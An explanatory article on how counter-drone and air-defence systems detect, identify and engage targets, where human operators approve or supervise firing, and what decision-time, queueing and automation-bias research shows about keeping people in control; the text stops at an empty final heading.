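# Autonomy in Counter-Drone and Air-Defence Systems: Command, Control and Human Oversight

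## How drones are detected and shot down, and where people decide

A counter-drone system uses sensors, software and weapons to find and stop drones. Counter-drone defence is part of air defence, which also protects ships, bases and cities against aircraft and missiles, and it shares most of that field's methods and vocabulary. Targets in the air move fast and often come several at a time, so armed forces have long automated part of the work. Since about 1980, navies have had guns that can find, track and fire at a missile without human help.

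Command and control means the people, authority, procedures and software through which a force decides on and directs its actions. In air defence it connects a radar crew, a battery commander, a regional headquarters and the computers they all use. Together they carry out the engagement sequence, the steps from detecting an object to firing at it and checking the result. Armed forces divide the sequence differently. JIATF 401, the US joint task force for drone defence, teaches four steps in its guidebook, which Task & Purpose lists as detect, track and identify, defeat, and report. The US Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, lists detecting, identifying, deciding and engaging. The Army issued a new edition in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*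 (2025), so some details of the 2023 text may have changed.

### Small drones, attack drones and missiles

The US Army sorts drones into five groups by weight, speed and operating height. Group 1 covers drones of up to 20 pounds (9 kilograms) that fly slower than 100 knots, such as the DJI Mavic, a consumer quadcopter. Group 3 goes up to 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms) and 250 knots, and includes the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that flies into its target and explodes. A drone covers a kilometre in about 19 seconds at 100 knots and about 8 seconds at 250 knots. A missile flying at the speed of sound takes about 3 seconds.

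A small, slow quadcopter can leave defenders less time to respond than a faster Shahed attack drone. The quadcopter reflects little radar energy and can take off from almost any patch of ground, so a unit may notice it only when it is already close. A Shahed may spend hours over defended territory, which gives successive radars a chance to detect it and a headquarters time to track it.

Missiles leave the least time to respond, but some are easy to identify. The US Army's general air-defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), notes that a ballistic missile has a distinct flight profile and advises commanders to base their rules for firing on the trajectory. Trajectory helps much less with drones, because both sides may fly the same model. The case for letting a machine fire is therefore strongest when there are only seconds to respond and the target is unmistakable, but a small drone over a crowded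 battlefield often meets only the first condition.

### One drone through the engagement sequence

An attack drone heading for an air base at 100 knots first appears as a faint radar echo, a radio emission, the sound of an engine or a warm spot in a thermal camera. Software separates such signals from birds and clutter and raises an alert. People have already decided where to place the sensors and which way to point them, and they use several kinds because no single kind detects everything. For example, a receiver that detects control signals will miss a drone flying a pre-programmed route with its radio link switched off. Units without electronic sensors post soldiers as air guards, who scan the sky by eye from positions 500 metres to 1.5 kilometres away.

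A single detection gives an object's position. Software joins a series of detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and presumed identity. It often merges tracks from many sensors into an air picture, the set of all tracks the defender currently has. An operator steps in mainly when the picture looks wrong, for instance when one aircraft appears twice. Tracking continues through all the later steps.

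Classification determines what kind of object has been detected. Software compares the object's speed, height, radar signature and radio emissions with stored patterns and proposes a label such as "fixed-wing drone". If the system has a camera, an operator can also look for wings, rotors and a payload.

Identification means establishing whose aircraft it is, which is much harder. The US Army's *FM 3-01* separates positive identification, which rests on the aircraft's observed characteristics, from procedural identification, which rests on whether it keeps to agreed routes, heights and times. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a form of positive identification in which a friendly aircraft answers a coded radio question in code. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because it may be civilian, its equipment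 may have failed, or it may never have carried any. The Army warns that many friendly and allied drones have no IFF and look like the enemy's. Commanders therefore also set hostile criteria, the conditions under which a track may count as hostile. An aircraft in an attack posture or a drone watching friendly troops can meet them. Software can test a track against the criteria, but in American doctrine the authority to assign an identity belongs to a commander.

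If other drones are in the air, software ranks them by estimated arrival time and likely target. People have to tell the software which targets are most important, because radar data can't show that a fuel depot matters more than a parked truck. US brigades set these priorities in advance, in a ranked list of what to protect.

The next step is to choose an effector, meaning whatever stops the drone: a missile, a gun, a jammer, a laser or an interceptor drone, which is a cheap drone that rams another aircraft or explodes near it. Software calculates which effectors can reach the target in time and may recommend one. The person who chooses also weighs the cost of the shot, the risk to people below, and whether the jammer would disrupt friendly radios on the same frequencies. Even a jammed drone can crash into a street. Jamming may also have no effect, because many drones on the civilian market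 can already navigate to a coordinate without a link to the pilot, as Aksu, Alwardt and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Approach to Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. JIATF 401 treats shooting as the last resort, after denial and disruption, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*. A defender can often follow that advice against a spy drone by hiding what it was sent to see. Once an explosive drone is on its final approach, the defender has few ways left to deny it its target.

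Authorisation is permission to fire at a particular target. It may come from a person who looks at the track and approves the shot, or from a setting that permits the machine in advance to fire at anything that meets its criteria. Machines then handle nearly all of the firing, including aiming ahead of the moving target, timing the fuse and guiding the missile.

After the shot, somebody has to find out whether the drone was stopped. If its track ends, the drone may have been destroyed or may have dropped behind a hill. The Army keeps its other weapons tracking the target during an engagement so that they can fire if the first one misses. Some systems use their own radar to assess the result and go straight on to the next target. People collect the wreckage and call a bomb disposal team if it may still hold explosives.

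### Decisions before the attack and after it

People can make decisions before the drone appears, during the engagement, and afterwards. Beforehand, commanders issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when and against what a force may fire. They also mark out zones and corridors for friendly aircraft, set the criteria for identifying a target as hostile, and decide whether to use a system's automatic mode if it has one.

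They also set the weapons control status, a standing order on how certain a crew must be of a target's identity before it fires. In American doctrine it has three levels. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order from higher command. Under "weapons tight", the normal level, it may fire at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

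Under both "tight" and "free", a crew may fire at a proven enemy but not at a proven friend. The difference is in how the crew must handle an unknown track, which it must leave alone under "tight" but may destroy under "free". A friendly drone without IFF is an unknown track, so whether a crew may shoot it down can depend on a status change made at a headquarters hours earlier. Commanders can limit the risk by applying different levels to different volumes of airspace or types of aircraft, for example "free" for drones and "tight" for helicopters. The right of self-defence overrides all three levels, though US Air Force doctrine adds that it may not extend to defending others. Crews therefore need to know in advance whether they may fire at a drone attacking a neighbouring unit.

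After an engagement, the US Army expects brigade staffs to assess how well the defence worked, adjust it, and pass the lessons up and down the chain of command. This review comes too late to change what the unit has just hit, but it is the only point at which people can study a case without time pressure. If a criterion nearly caused a mistake, they can change it the same day.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

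During the engagement, a person can approve the shot or veto it. With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves that engagement, so it does not fire if the operator does nothing. With a human on the loop, the system can fire by itself unless the person watching stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene. Lawyers and diplomats have their own disputed definitions of an autonomous weapon, but the basic idea is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

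*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) gives examples of each arrangement. The British Rapier missile system keeps a human in the loop. Its radar finds the target and checks whether it is friendly. In the optical mode, an operator then searches for the aircraft through a telescope, holds the crosshairs on it with a joystick and fires. The missile flies along the operator's line of sight, so the operator has to keep following the target until the missile reaches it.

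MANTIS is a German system of up to six 35-millimetre guns that the German armed forces ordered to protect their bases in Afghanistan against rockets and mortar shells. Its operators study the air situation and decide whether to activate the guns. MANTIS then detects and engages targets by itself, with a reported reaction time of 4 to 5 seconds. The crew stays on the loop and can shut it down quickly if it picks a wrong target.

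The AK-630M, a Russian ship gun that entered service in 1979, is the nearest example of a system that can run with the human out of the loop. Watts and Bode cite a description of it as "completely automatic" and in no need of human supervision, but in the same catalogue entry they describe a human operator supervising the gun from a command centre. A brochure can establish that the gun is able to work unsupervised, but not that a crew has ever used it that way.

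The Phalanx, an American ship gun, is the clearest example of why these labels describe a mode of operation rather than a machine. It has a manual and an automatic mode, and crews use the automatic one when they expect to have too little time to deliberate. According to Watts and Bode, the search radar picks up an incoming object at about 10 miles, and the software starts a track and gives it a priority. The software then confirms the object as a threat, and a second radar locks on at about 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles and continues until the radar shows that the threat is defeated, then turns to the next target or stops. No step requires a person, although the crew can override the gun by hand. The human is on the loop when a sailor at the console understands the situation, but a sailor who has no time to take it in cannot use the override effectively.

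The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) gives the firing rate against missiles and aircraft as 4,500 rounds a minute and the magazine as 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of fire. Firing at something harmless therefore uses up part of a very small supply. The version that the Navy first installed in 1999 gave operators more to do when targets were slower and harder to tell apart. It added a stabilised camera and control stations so that they could look at helicopters and small boats before firing.

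The Phalanx has had accidents in both automatic and manual mode. Watts and Bode record that the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett malfunctioned in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War, while defending the battleship USS Missouri against Iraqi missiles. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E aircraft that was towing a practice target. Its Phalanx had locked onto the aircraft instead of the target, but the gun was in manual mode and fired after the gunnery officer ordered it to. A review board concluded that the officer had given the order too early.

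### Central and local control

The person who approves a shot may be at a higher headquarters rather than beside the weapon. Under centralised control, as the US Army defines it in *FM 3-01*, a fire unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each target. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors the unit and intervenes only to prevent an attack on a friendly aircraft or to stop two units from firing at the same target. The choice between approval and veto therefore also applies between headquarters and unit. Centralised control lowers the risk of friendly fire (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces), while decentralised control makes a unit more likely to engage an enemy as soon as it comes into range.

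Crews of the Patriot, a long-range missile system, typically receive orders to engage aircraft from a higher headquarters by voice or data link. Crews of the Avenger, a short-range system mounted on a vehicle, more often identify aircraft by eye and fire under the current weapons control status. When a headquarters directs the fight, it can restrict firing with specific orders. "Hold fire" stops all firing and, where the technology allows, prevents missiles already in flight from hitting. "Cease fire" stops firing at one target but lets missiles in flight continue. "Engage hold", which exists only for Patriot and the THAAD missile-defence system, stops a system in automatic mode from engaging a particular track, mainly to avoid wasting a second missile.

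Soldiers at the front are usually the first to see small drones. A platoon's warning passes by radio to the company, then the battalion, then the brigade, and each relay takes time. The US Army therefore lets units delegate the authority to fire at drones to lower levels, and tells them to weigh the quicker response against the danger of shooting down their own drones. Not every battalion has the equipment that displays the air picture, and some depend on what higher headquarters send them, so the soldiers best placed to fire in time often know least about which friendly drones are in the air.

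A unit may also lose all contact with its headquarters because of jamming, damage or a broken radio. The Army calls what follows "autonomous operations", a confusing term here because it refers to a crew working alone, not a weapon that fires by itself. The commander of the fire unit then takes full responsibility and acts on the existing rules of engagement, the last weapons control status and earlier directives. Without such orders, the crew would have to make up its own rules during an attack. It might let a drone through because it had no permission to fire, or fire at a returning friendly aircraft because it lacked information. Orders given in advance also go out of date, because after some hours without contact the crew no longer knows whether the friendly flight plan behind them still holds.

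### Old automation and newer additions

Watts and Bode count 28 systems in their catalogue (its contents page lists 27), operated by at least sixty states. Several that can run the whole sequence automatically date from the 1970s. Britain's Sea Wolf ship missile entered service in 1979. Once the crew had activated it, it assigned and engaged targets by itself, though an officer in the operations room could overrule a launch. A prototype of the Dutch Goalkeeper gun had its first naval tests in 1979 too. These systems were a response to anti-ship missiles, which had sunk the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967 and flew too low and too fast for defences built against aircraft. The catalogue gives reaction times for only some short-range systems, mostly between 3 and 6 seconds.

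Bode and Watts argue in a companion report, *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), that this long practice has moved operators from active control to passive supervision, and that human control has lost its meaning in some situations. They consider what the operator can do at the moment of firing more decisive than anything settled at earlier stages such as development. The catalogue supports their claim that the technical ability to fire automatically is old and widespread. It is much weaker evidence of what operators do, because it draws on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' fact sheets and press reports. For example, the entry on the French Crotale system lists a brief operator veto, but the sentence quoted in support is about overriding the choice of sensor, not stopping a missile. Bode and Watts admit that they cannot see the rules of engagement under which crews work. In *Written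 Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told the British Parliament in 2023 that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike.

Newer software changes how targets are identified and assessed more than how the decision to fire is made. The old ship guns relied on radar and fairly simple criteria, such as whether an object was flying fast and straight at the ship. This works poorly for small, slow drones, which can be confused with birds or friendly drones. Cameras help, and at first a person looked at the images. A Crotale upgrade for Finland, for example, which its maker Thales described in 2018, added a thermal camera so that operators could see what a radar dot was. Image-recognition software trained on many pictures of aircraft does part of this work by suggesting what an object is or keeping a moving target in the frame. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency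 in the Military Domain* describes the same technique in loitering munitions, drones that circle before they strike, and adds that a person usually still approves the attack. Russian media have also reported that software for the Pantsir, a vehicle with guns and missiles, assesses the danger of each target and picks a tactic without waiting for analysis at a command post.

A person can still redirect an interceptor drone in flight, which is not possible with gun shells or most missiles. If the interceptor has a camera and a working radio link, its pilot can approach the target, look at it and turn away, so the decision to launch can be separate from the decision to destroy the target. If jamming cuts the link or onboard software takes over for the final approach, the pilot has to make the second decision before losing contact.

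## How much time a person has to decide

The main argument for automating air defence is that people are too slow for the number of drones they face. Grigoraș and Mușat, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, write that operators of current counter-drone systems analyse every radar track and activate every weapon by hand, so a swarm can get through while they work. The paper proposes that people keep the authority to identify targets, while the machine chooses the weapon and carries out the engagement. Volkov, Oriehov and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Methods for Countering Drone-Based Airborne Threats*, call for a detection, evaluation and response cycle of less than 5 seconds. Neither paper measures how long an operator needs, but the time available can be calculated from distances and speeds.

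### One drone

Decision time is what remains for a person after subtracting machine processing and the interceptor's flight:

T = (D − R) ÷ v − F − M

D is the range at which sensors detect the drone, R is the distance from the defended site at which the interceptor has to hit it, and v is the drone's speed. (D − R)/v is therefore the time the drone takes to fly from detection to interception. F is the interceptor's flight time, and M is the machine's processing time.

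Suppose that sensors detect a drone at 20 km and that the interceptor must hit it at 5 km. The interceptor takes off from the defended site and flies at 300 km/h, and the software needs 30 seconds to build a track and propose an identity. These numbers are illustrative, but the two drone speeds below come from the war in Ukraine. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Armele ce se pot dovedi decisive pentru armatele NATO* gives 185 km/h for the Shahed, and UA.News' *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h* gives about 400 km/h for Russia's jet-powered drones.

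| | Drone at 185 km/h | Drone at 400 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 20 km to 5 km | 292 s | 135 s |
| Minus interceptor flight | 60 s | 60 s |
| Minus machine processing | 30 s | 30 s |
| Decision time | 202 s | 45 s |

The jet-powered drone is about twice as fast but leaves less than a quarter of the time to decide, because the interceptor and the software take 90 seconds in both cases.

Even so, 45 seconds is enough for one decision that takes 20. The jet-powered drone flies 2.2 km in those 20 seconds, so the sensors must detect it at least 17.2 km away if a person has to approve the engagement, compared with 15 km for a fully automatic system. For a single jet-powered drone, delegating the decision therefore changes the outcome only if detection happens between 15 and 17.2 km. A person has time to decide if the drone is detected farther out, and even an automatic system is too late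 if it is detected closer in. For the slower drone, this band is only 1 km wide.

A defender who uses all the available time to decide on the first shot has no time for a second. *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* (Atkinson and Kress, 2025) models a defender who fires, looks at the result and fires again if necessary. If each interceptor hits with probability p and the defender can fire up to N at one target, the target gets through with probability (1 − p)^N. With p at 0.7, that is 30% for one interceptor and 9% for two. Firing both at once also gives 9%, but it always uses two interceptors, while firing again only after a miss uses 1.3 on average. Slow approval can therefore increase the number of interceptors used as well as the number of targets that get through. The paper takes the number of firing opportunities as given and does not model an approval delay,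 so it does not show how often this happens.

### Many drones at once

If several drones arrive together and the operator approves each engagement separately, the number approved in time is the decision time divided by the time per approval, rounded down. At 20 seconds per approval, one operator can approve engagements against ten drones flying at 185 km/h, but only two jet-powered drones flying at 400 km/h. A system with a human in the loop will not fire at the third jet-powered drone, while one with a human on the loop may fire at it even though nobody has looked at the track.

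The table shows how many simultaneous arrivals the defender can clear if one thing changes and the rest of the example stays the same.

| Arrangement | At 185 km/h | At 400 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, 20 s per drone | 10 | 2 |
| Two operators | 20 | 4 |
| Processing in 5 s instead of 30 s | 11 | 3 |
| Detection at 40 km instead of 20 km | 29 | 11 |
| Groups of five, 20 s per group | 50 | 10 |
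| Groups of five, 40 s per group | 25 | 5 |

ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) warned that a swarm may one day require faster decisions than a single person can make. A defender can add operators, and two have double the capacity of one if they divide the tracks cleanly. They lose part of that gain if both work on the same drone or each assumes the other is handling it. Clearing ten jet-powered drones would take five operators.

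Earlier detection helps most against fast drones. Doubling the detection range from 20 to 40 km raises the decision time for a jet-powered drone from 45 to 225 seconds, because the 90 seconds are fixed. If a hill hides the drone until it is 17 km away, only 18 seconds remain, which is too little time for even one approval.

Group approval gives the largest numbers in the table. According to DroneXL (2026), the US military's Africa Command has tested a system, CURTAIN CALL, in which one approval launches a swarm of interceptors that form a barrier in front of the incoming threat. A person still authorises the use of force, but the decision covers a set of objects. The operator's control depends on whether they have checked every member of the group and whether the system can add a track after the approval. Group approval saves no time if checking a group of five takes as long as five separate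 checks.

Drones in a real attack seldom arrive all at once or at even intervals. Suppose they arrive at random, two a minute on average, and an operator handles them in order, taking an average of 20 seconds per approval, with some variation. The operator is busy only two-thirds of the time. But in the simplest queueing model, which assumes exponentially distributed approval times, about 47% of approvals come more than 45 seconds after the track reaches the operator, which is too late for jet-powered drones. About 3% come after more than 202 seconds. A manageable average workload therefore does not ensure that decisions are made in time.

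The 20 seconds is the least reliable number in the example. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) finds that performance depends on how clearly the interface presents merged tracks and alerts and how few actions it requires. Small Wars Journal's *C-UAS Operations* (2026) describes an operator who loses her grasp of the situation because she has to switch between many windows on several monitors. An approval might take her a minute.

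Research on people who control their own drones uses a similar calculation, called *fan-out*. *FleetScape* (2026) explains that fan-out uses activity time (how long a drone works usefully without attention) and interaction time (how long the person spends on it) to estimate the largest number of drones one person can control. But the number of drones alone may be a poor guide to workload. IEEE Spectrum reported on a study of people commanding large robot swarms. Only 3% of workload estimates showed overload, most often when the commander had to devise several new tactics or check which vehicles were available. This is encouraging for group approval, although these commanders already knew that every robot was theirs.

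### When weapons run out before people do

The operations research of 2025 and 2026 deals much more with busy weapons than with busy operators. *Comprehensive Model of Counteraction Against Unmanned Aircraft* (Rosliakov and Horielyshev, 2025) treats drones approaching a Ukrainian nuclear installation as customers in a queue who leave if nobody serves them in time. The servers are mobile fire groups, which are teams with machine guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Their reaction time includes getting ready, driving to a firing position and preparing to shoot. That time and the drone's speed determine how far out the defended zone must begin.

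*The States' Final Probabilities Analytical Description in an Incompletely Accessible Queuing System* (Gorodnov and Druzhynin, 2025) adds that attackers come in groups. If five aircraft enter an area where three missile systems are free, the systems fire on three aircraft and the other two fly through, even if the systems were idle a minute earlier. The same equations could be applied to operators instead of missile systems, but the paper does not do this, and doing it well would require measured approval times.

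*A Novel Approach to Quantify Counter-Drone System Effectiveness Against UAS Swarms* (Hotters, Kalliatakis and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks by 200 to 400 Shahed-like drones on a long-range air-defence unit and five short-range guns. The guns' range and the number of rounds they needed per kill mattered most, while the speed at which their turrets turned mattered little. Limited ammunition partly explains this. Each gun carries 640 rounds, so the five guns have 3,200 in total, enough for 16 rounds per drone against 200 drones or 8 against 400. The simulated guns needed an average of 7 to 23 rounds per kill, depending on the settings. At most of those settings, the guns would run out of ammunition before they had dealt with a 400-drone attack, however quickly someone approved the shots. The study did not vary operator delay, so it cannot show how much that delay matters compared with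 the other factors.

A shortage of pilots can limit the use of interceptor drones. According to an Adevărul article relaying a report by The Telegraph, Ukraine would need at least one interceptor per Shahed and a pilot for each. An officer who approves ten launches in 200 seconds gains little if only four pilots are on duty.

Automating a single step removes little of the risk of failure. *Probability Modelling of Air Defence Procedures* (Stary, 2026) simulates the engagement sequence as a chain in which each step depends on earlier ones. In its scenario for a saturated attack, six of the steps each have a 95% chance of success. Multiplying these gives a 74% chance that all six succeed, and making one of them perfect would raise this to 77%. Stary chose illustrative probabilities because the real ones are sensitive, but the multiplication holds for any chain of independent steps.

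### Which weapon for which drone

Once there are several drones and several weapons, somebody or something has to match them. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In its basic form the defender chooses the assignment that minimises

Σᵢ Vᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here i numbers the drones and j the weapons. Vᵢ is the loss if drone i gets through, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon j stops drone i. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the defender assigns weapon j to drone i and 0 if not, and each weapon can go to at most one drone. The product Πⱼ is the probability that a drone survives every weapon aimed at it. A weapon not assigned to that drone has an exponent of 0, so it contributes a factor of 1. The sum Σᵢ is the total expected loss from all drones.

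In a hypothetical attack, one drone is heading for a fuel depot (V = 10) and another for a truck (V = 4). The defender has one missile and one jammer. The missile stops the depot drone with probability 0.9 and the truck drone with probability 0.8. The jammer stops the depot drone with probability 0.7, but the truck drone with probability only 0.2 because it follows a pre-programmed route.

| Missile at | Jammer at | Expected loss |
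|---|---|---|
| Depot drone | Truck drone | 10 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 |
| Truck drone | Depot drone | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.2 = 3.8 |
| Depot drone | Depot drone | 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 4 = 4.3 |
| Truck drone | Truck drone | 10 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 10.64 |

The best plan sends the missile at the less important drone, and few people would choose that plan at a glance. With ten weapons and ten drones, there are ten billion ways to assign each weapon to a drone, and no operator can compare them all in 45 seconds.

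Computers also take shortcuts, because exact methods become impractical for large cases. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of the problem's history that the problem is NP-complete. A common substitute is a greedy method that repeatedly makes the single assignment that reduces the expected loss most. In the example, it would first send the missile at the depot drone and then the jammer at the truck drone, for a loss of 4.2 instead of 3.8. The paper's own algorithm lets separate units bid for targets on this principle without a central computer, which a single hit could destroy.

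With identical weapons and identical targets, a defender can assign interceptors by a simple rule. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that a defender who fires everything in one salvo should spread the interceptors as evenly as possible across the targets. With 21 interceptors against ten drones and a hit probability of 0.8, an even spread misses 3.7% of the drones on average, while random assignment misses 17.4%. Batteries that choose targets without knowing what their neighbours are firing at may come close to random assignment, so the difference roughly measures the benefit of coordination. The difference is smaller when interceptors are less accurate or much more plentiful.

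Machine learning can improve on fixed rules when the targets differ. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) simulated 50 drones attacking three zones defended by four effectors. A program trained by trial and error to choose each effector's next target allowed less damage on average than a hand-written rule. The drones followed fixed paths and did not react to the defence, though a real attacker might. Palmas presents the program as support for a controller or a human operator. But it chooses targets for all four effectors in a simulation that advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so an operator could at most approve its general plan.

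The theoretical case for automating part of an engagement is strongest for weapon assignment, provided that people control the inputs. If the commander values the depot at 20 instead of 10, the best plan in the example sends both weapons at the depot drone and leaves the truck undefended. The formula also treats every target on the list as hostile, so the software will assign a weapon to a friendly aircraft if one is listed.

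### How many "hostile" labels are wrong

Suppose the air picture contains 20 hostile tracks and 2,000 friendly or civil ones. A classifier correctly labels 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly labels 1% of the others as hostile. It produces 19 correct "hostile" labels and 20 false ones, so 51% of its "hostile" labels are wrong, although it classifies about 99% of all tracks correctly.

About half of the hostile labels are wrong because the base rate, the share of hostile tracks among all tracks, is low. A 1% error rate on the many friendly and civil tracks produces about as many hostile labels as a 95% detection rate on the few hostile ones. Better detection would hardly help, because half of the labels would still be wrong even if the classifier found all 20 hostile tracks. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would reduce the share of wrong labels to about 10%, as would closing the airspace until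 only 200 friendly and civil tracks remained. The share would also be about 10% in a mass attack with 200 hostile drones, even with the same classifier. A test in which half of the objects are hostile is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the same software on a quiet night near an airport.

Operators also spend decision time checking false labels. If the operator's list mixes correct and false labels in these proportions, one person can check ten tracks in 202 seconds, but only about five of them will be hostile. In 45 seconds, the same person can check two tracks, of which about one will be hostile. Approving ten labels as a group without further checks would mean firing at about five friendly or civil aircraft.

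A second check can remove most of these errors if it is independent of the first. An operator who recognises 90% of the false labels and passes 95% of the correct ones would leave two false labels among 20. But an operator looking at the same radar data as the software may repeat its mistakes, and automation bias can lead the operator to accept the software's labels without properly checking them.

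The harm a false label can cause also depends on whether anyone is on board the aircraft. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American airpower think tank, proposes in *Defeating the Drones* that air bases label tracks as manned or unmanned as well as friend or foe. A commander with seconds left could then fire at an unidentified object labelled unmanned without fear of killing a crew. But that label can also be wrong, and debris can still hurt people on the ground.

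### More sensors or more delegation

Defenders can also gain time by detecting drones earlier. The Mitchell Institute says that 30 minutes may allow a defender to gather forces against a raid, while 3 minutes may barely be enough to take cover. Ukraine has placed sensors hundreds of miles beyond its air bases, so fighter jets or interceptor drones can often meet an attack on its way. A drone takes 52 minutes to cover 100 miles (160 km) at 185 km/h and 24 minutes at 400 km/h, which in either case is enough time for a person to make the decision.

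Distant sensors do not help against a drone that takes off nearby. In Operation Spider Web, Ukrainian agents launched quadcopters from trucks deep inside Russia against bombers parked on airfields. Sensors are also targets. The Mitchell Institute reports that a small Iranian drone destroyed a Sentinel air-defence radar in Iraq in March 2026. A defender who relies on early warning to keep a person in the loop needs spare sensors and a rule for what happens when the warning fails.

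Earlier detection helps only if someone acts on it. At Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, radar detected an incoming drone before it killed three soldiers in January 2024. According to the Mitchell Institute's account of the Army's investigation, a friendly drone returning to base distracted the soldiers on duty, and they did not recognise the incoming one as a threat. Even a couple of minutes of warning could have let people take cover. An automatic alarm might have helped, but a system that fired by itself would have had to tell the two drones apart.

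Longer-range sensors also pick up more friendly and civil aircraft. Doubling the detection range quadruples the area covered. If the 2,000 friendly and civil tracks in the earlier example were evenly spread, there would now be 8,000, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 80 false labels alongside 19 correct ones. But the defender could also watch each track for longer before deciding, which should lower the false-alarm rate. Which effect is larger depends on how much the extra time improves the accuracy of people and classifiers, and this has to be measured.

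## Experiments on people who work with automated identification

A person who approves or supervises a machine's choice of target can prevent a mistake only if they notice that the machine is wrong. Psychologists test whether people notice such errors by giving them a task, an automated aid that sometimes errs, and the power to overrule it.

People can rely on automated identification too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to accept the machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A crew commits an error of commission if it shoots down an airliner that the software has labelled hostile, and an error of omission if it lets an attack drone through because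 the software has labelled it a bird. Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, leads people to reject correct output. Many false alarms can have this effect, because a crew that has dismissed twenty of them may also dismiss a real alarm.

### Data or a recommendation

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury had participants identify and engage targets in an air-defence task. An imperfect aid gave them either data on a target's status or a recommended identification, and its errors did more harm when it gave a recommendation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes this experiment and a more realistic one by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007).

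Participants in the later experiment saw a map of enemy and friendly units. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly one to fight it. One version of the aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the choice open. The other versions ranked all the pairings, showed the best three, or named a single best one. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

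Correct recommendations made participants faster and more accurate, and a single best answer improved accuracy most. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the neutral list. It fell more steeply with the more reliable aid, which was right 80% of the time. Parasuraman and colleagues call this a paradox of automation, in which people look for errors less as errors become rarer.

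A more reliable aid can still be the better choice even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that people catch half of the errors of an aid that is right 60% of the time, but only 30% of the errors of one that is right 80% of the time. In 100 decisions, 20 errors would get past them with the weaker aid and 14 with the better one. But human checking adds less as machines improve, so a designer can't estimate how many errors will get through by multiplying the machine's error rate by a fixed human one.

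Parasuraman and colleagues recommend highly automating the collection and analysis of information, but keeping people involved in decisions about lethal force and leaving the final decision to them. They describe the THAAD missile-defence system as highly automated up to and including the selection of a decision, with a person in control of carrying it out. That person receives a finished recommendation, and Rovira's participants missed the most errors under this arrangement. Providing a neutral list instead would take longer, and a crew with 45 seconds to deal with a jet-powered drone may not have the extra time.

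### Trust in an imperfect device

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a friend-or-foe device for infantry in experiments published in 2009. A laser on the soldier's rifle sends a signal to a transponder on another soldier's helmet. As with IFF on aircraft, a reply identifies a friend, but the absence of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy.

A soldier should give less weight to a transponder's silence when the device is less reliable. Suppose that half of the figures a soldier meets are friends and half are enemies, and that the transponder answers for 80% of friends. Out of 100 figures, 50 enemies and 10 friends stay silent, so a silent figure is an enemy 83% of the time. If the transponder answers for only 60% of friends, that probability falls to 71%. A soldier who considered both kinds of mistake equally bad should shoot at a silent figure unless its appearance is more than 5 times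 as likely for a friend as for an enemy with the better device, or 2.5 times with the worse one. Since shooting a friend is usually the worse mistake, weaker evidence that the figure is a friend should be enough to hold fire.

The researchers compared participants' behaviour with the best possible threshold of this kind. They used signal detection theory, which measures how well a person tells enemies from friends (sensitivity) and how readily the person shoots (response bias). Both measures are calculated from the share of enemies and the share of friends that the person shoots. A person relies on the device too much if they shoot at silent figures more readily than its reliability justifies.

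*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of the Canadian military research project behind this work, reports that participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability for themselves. They trusted it more when they believed it was reliable, and relied on it more when they trusted it, but their beliefs were often wrong. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. In a second experiment, changing how the device was activated and how it presented its answer affected trust but generally not reliance, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing how people use the device.

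### Civilians and cadets identify aircraft

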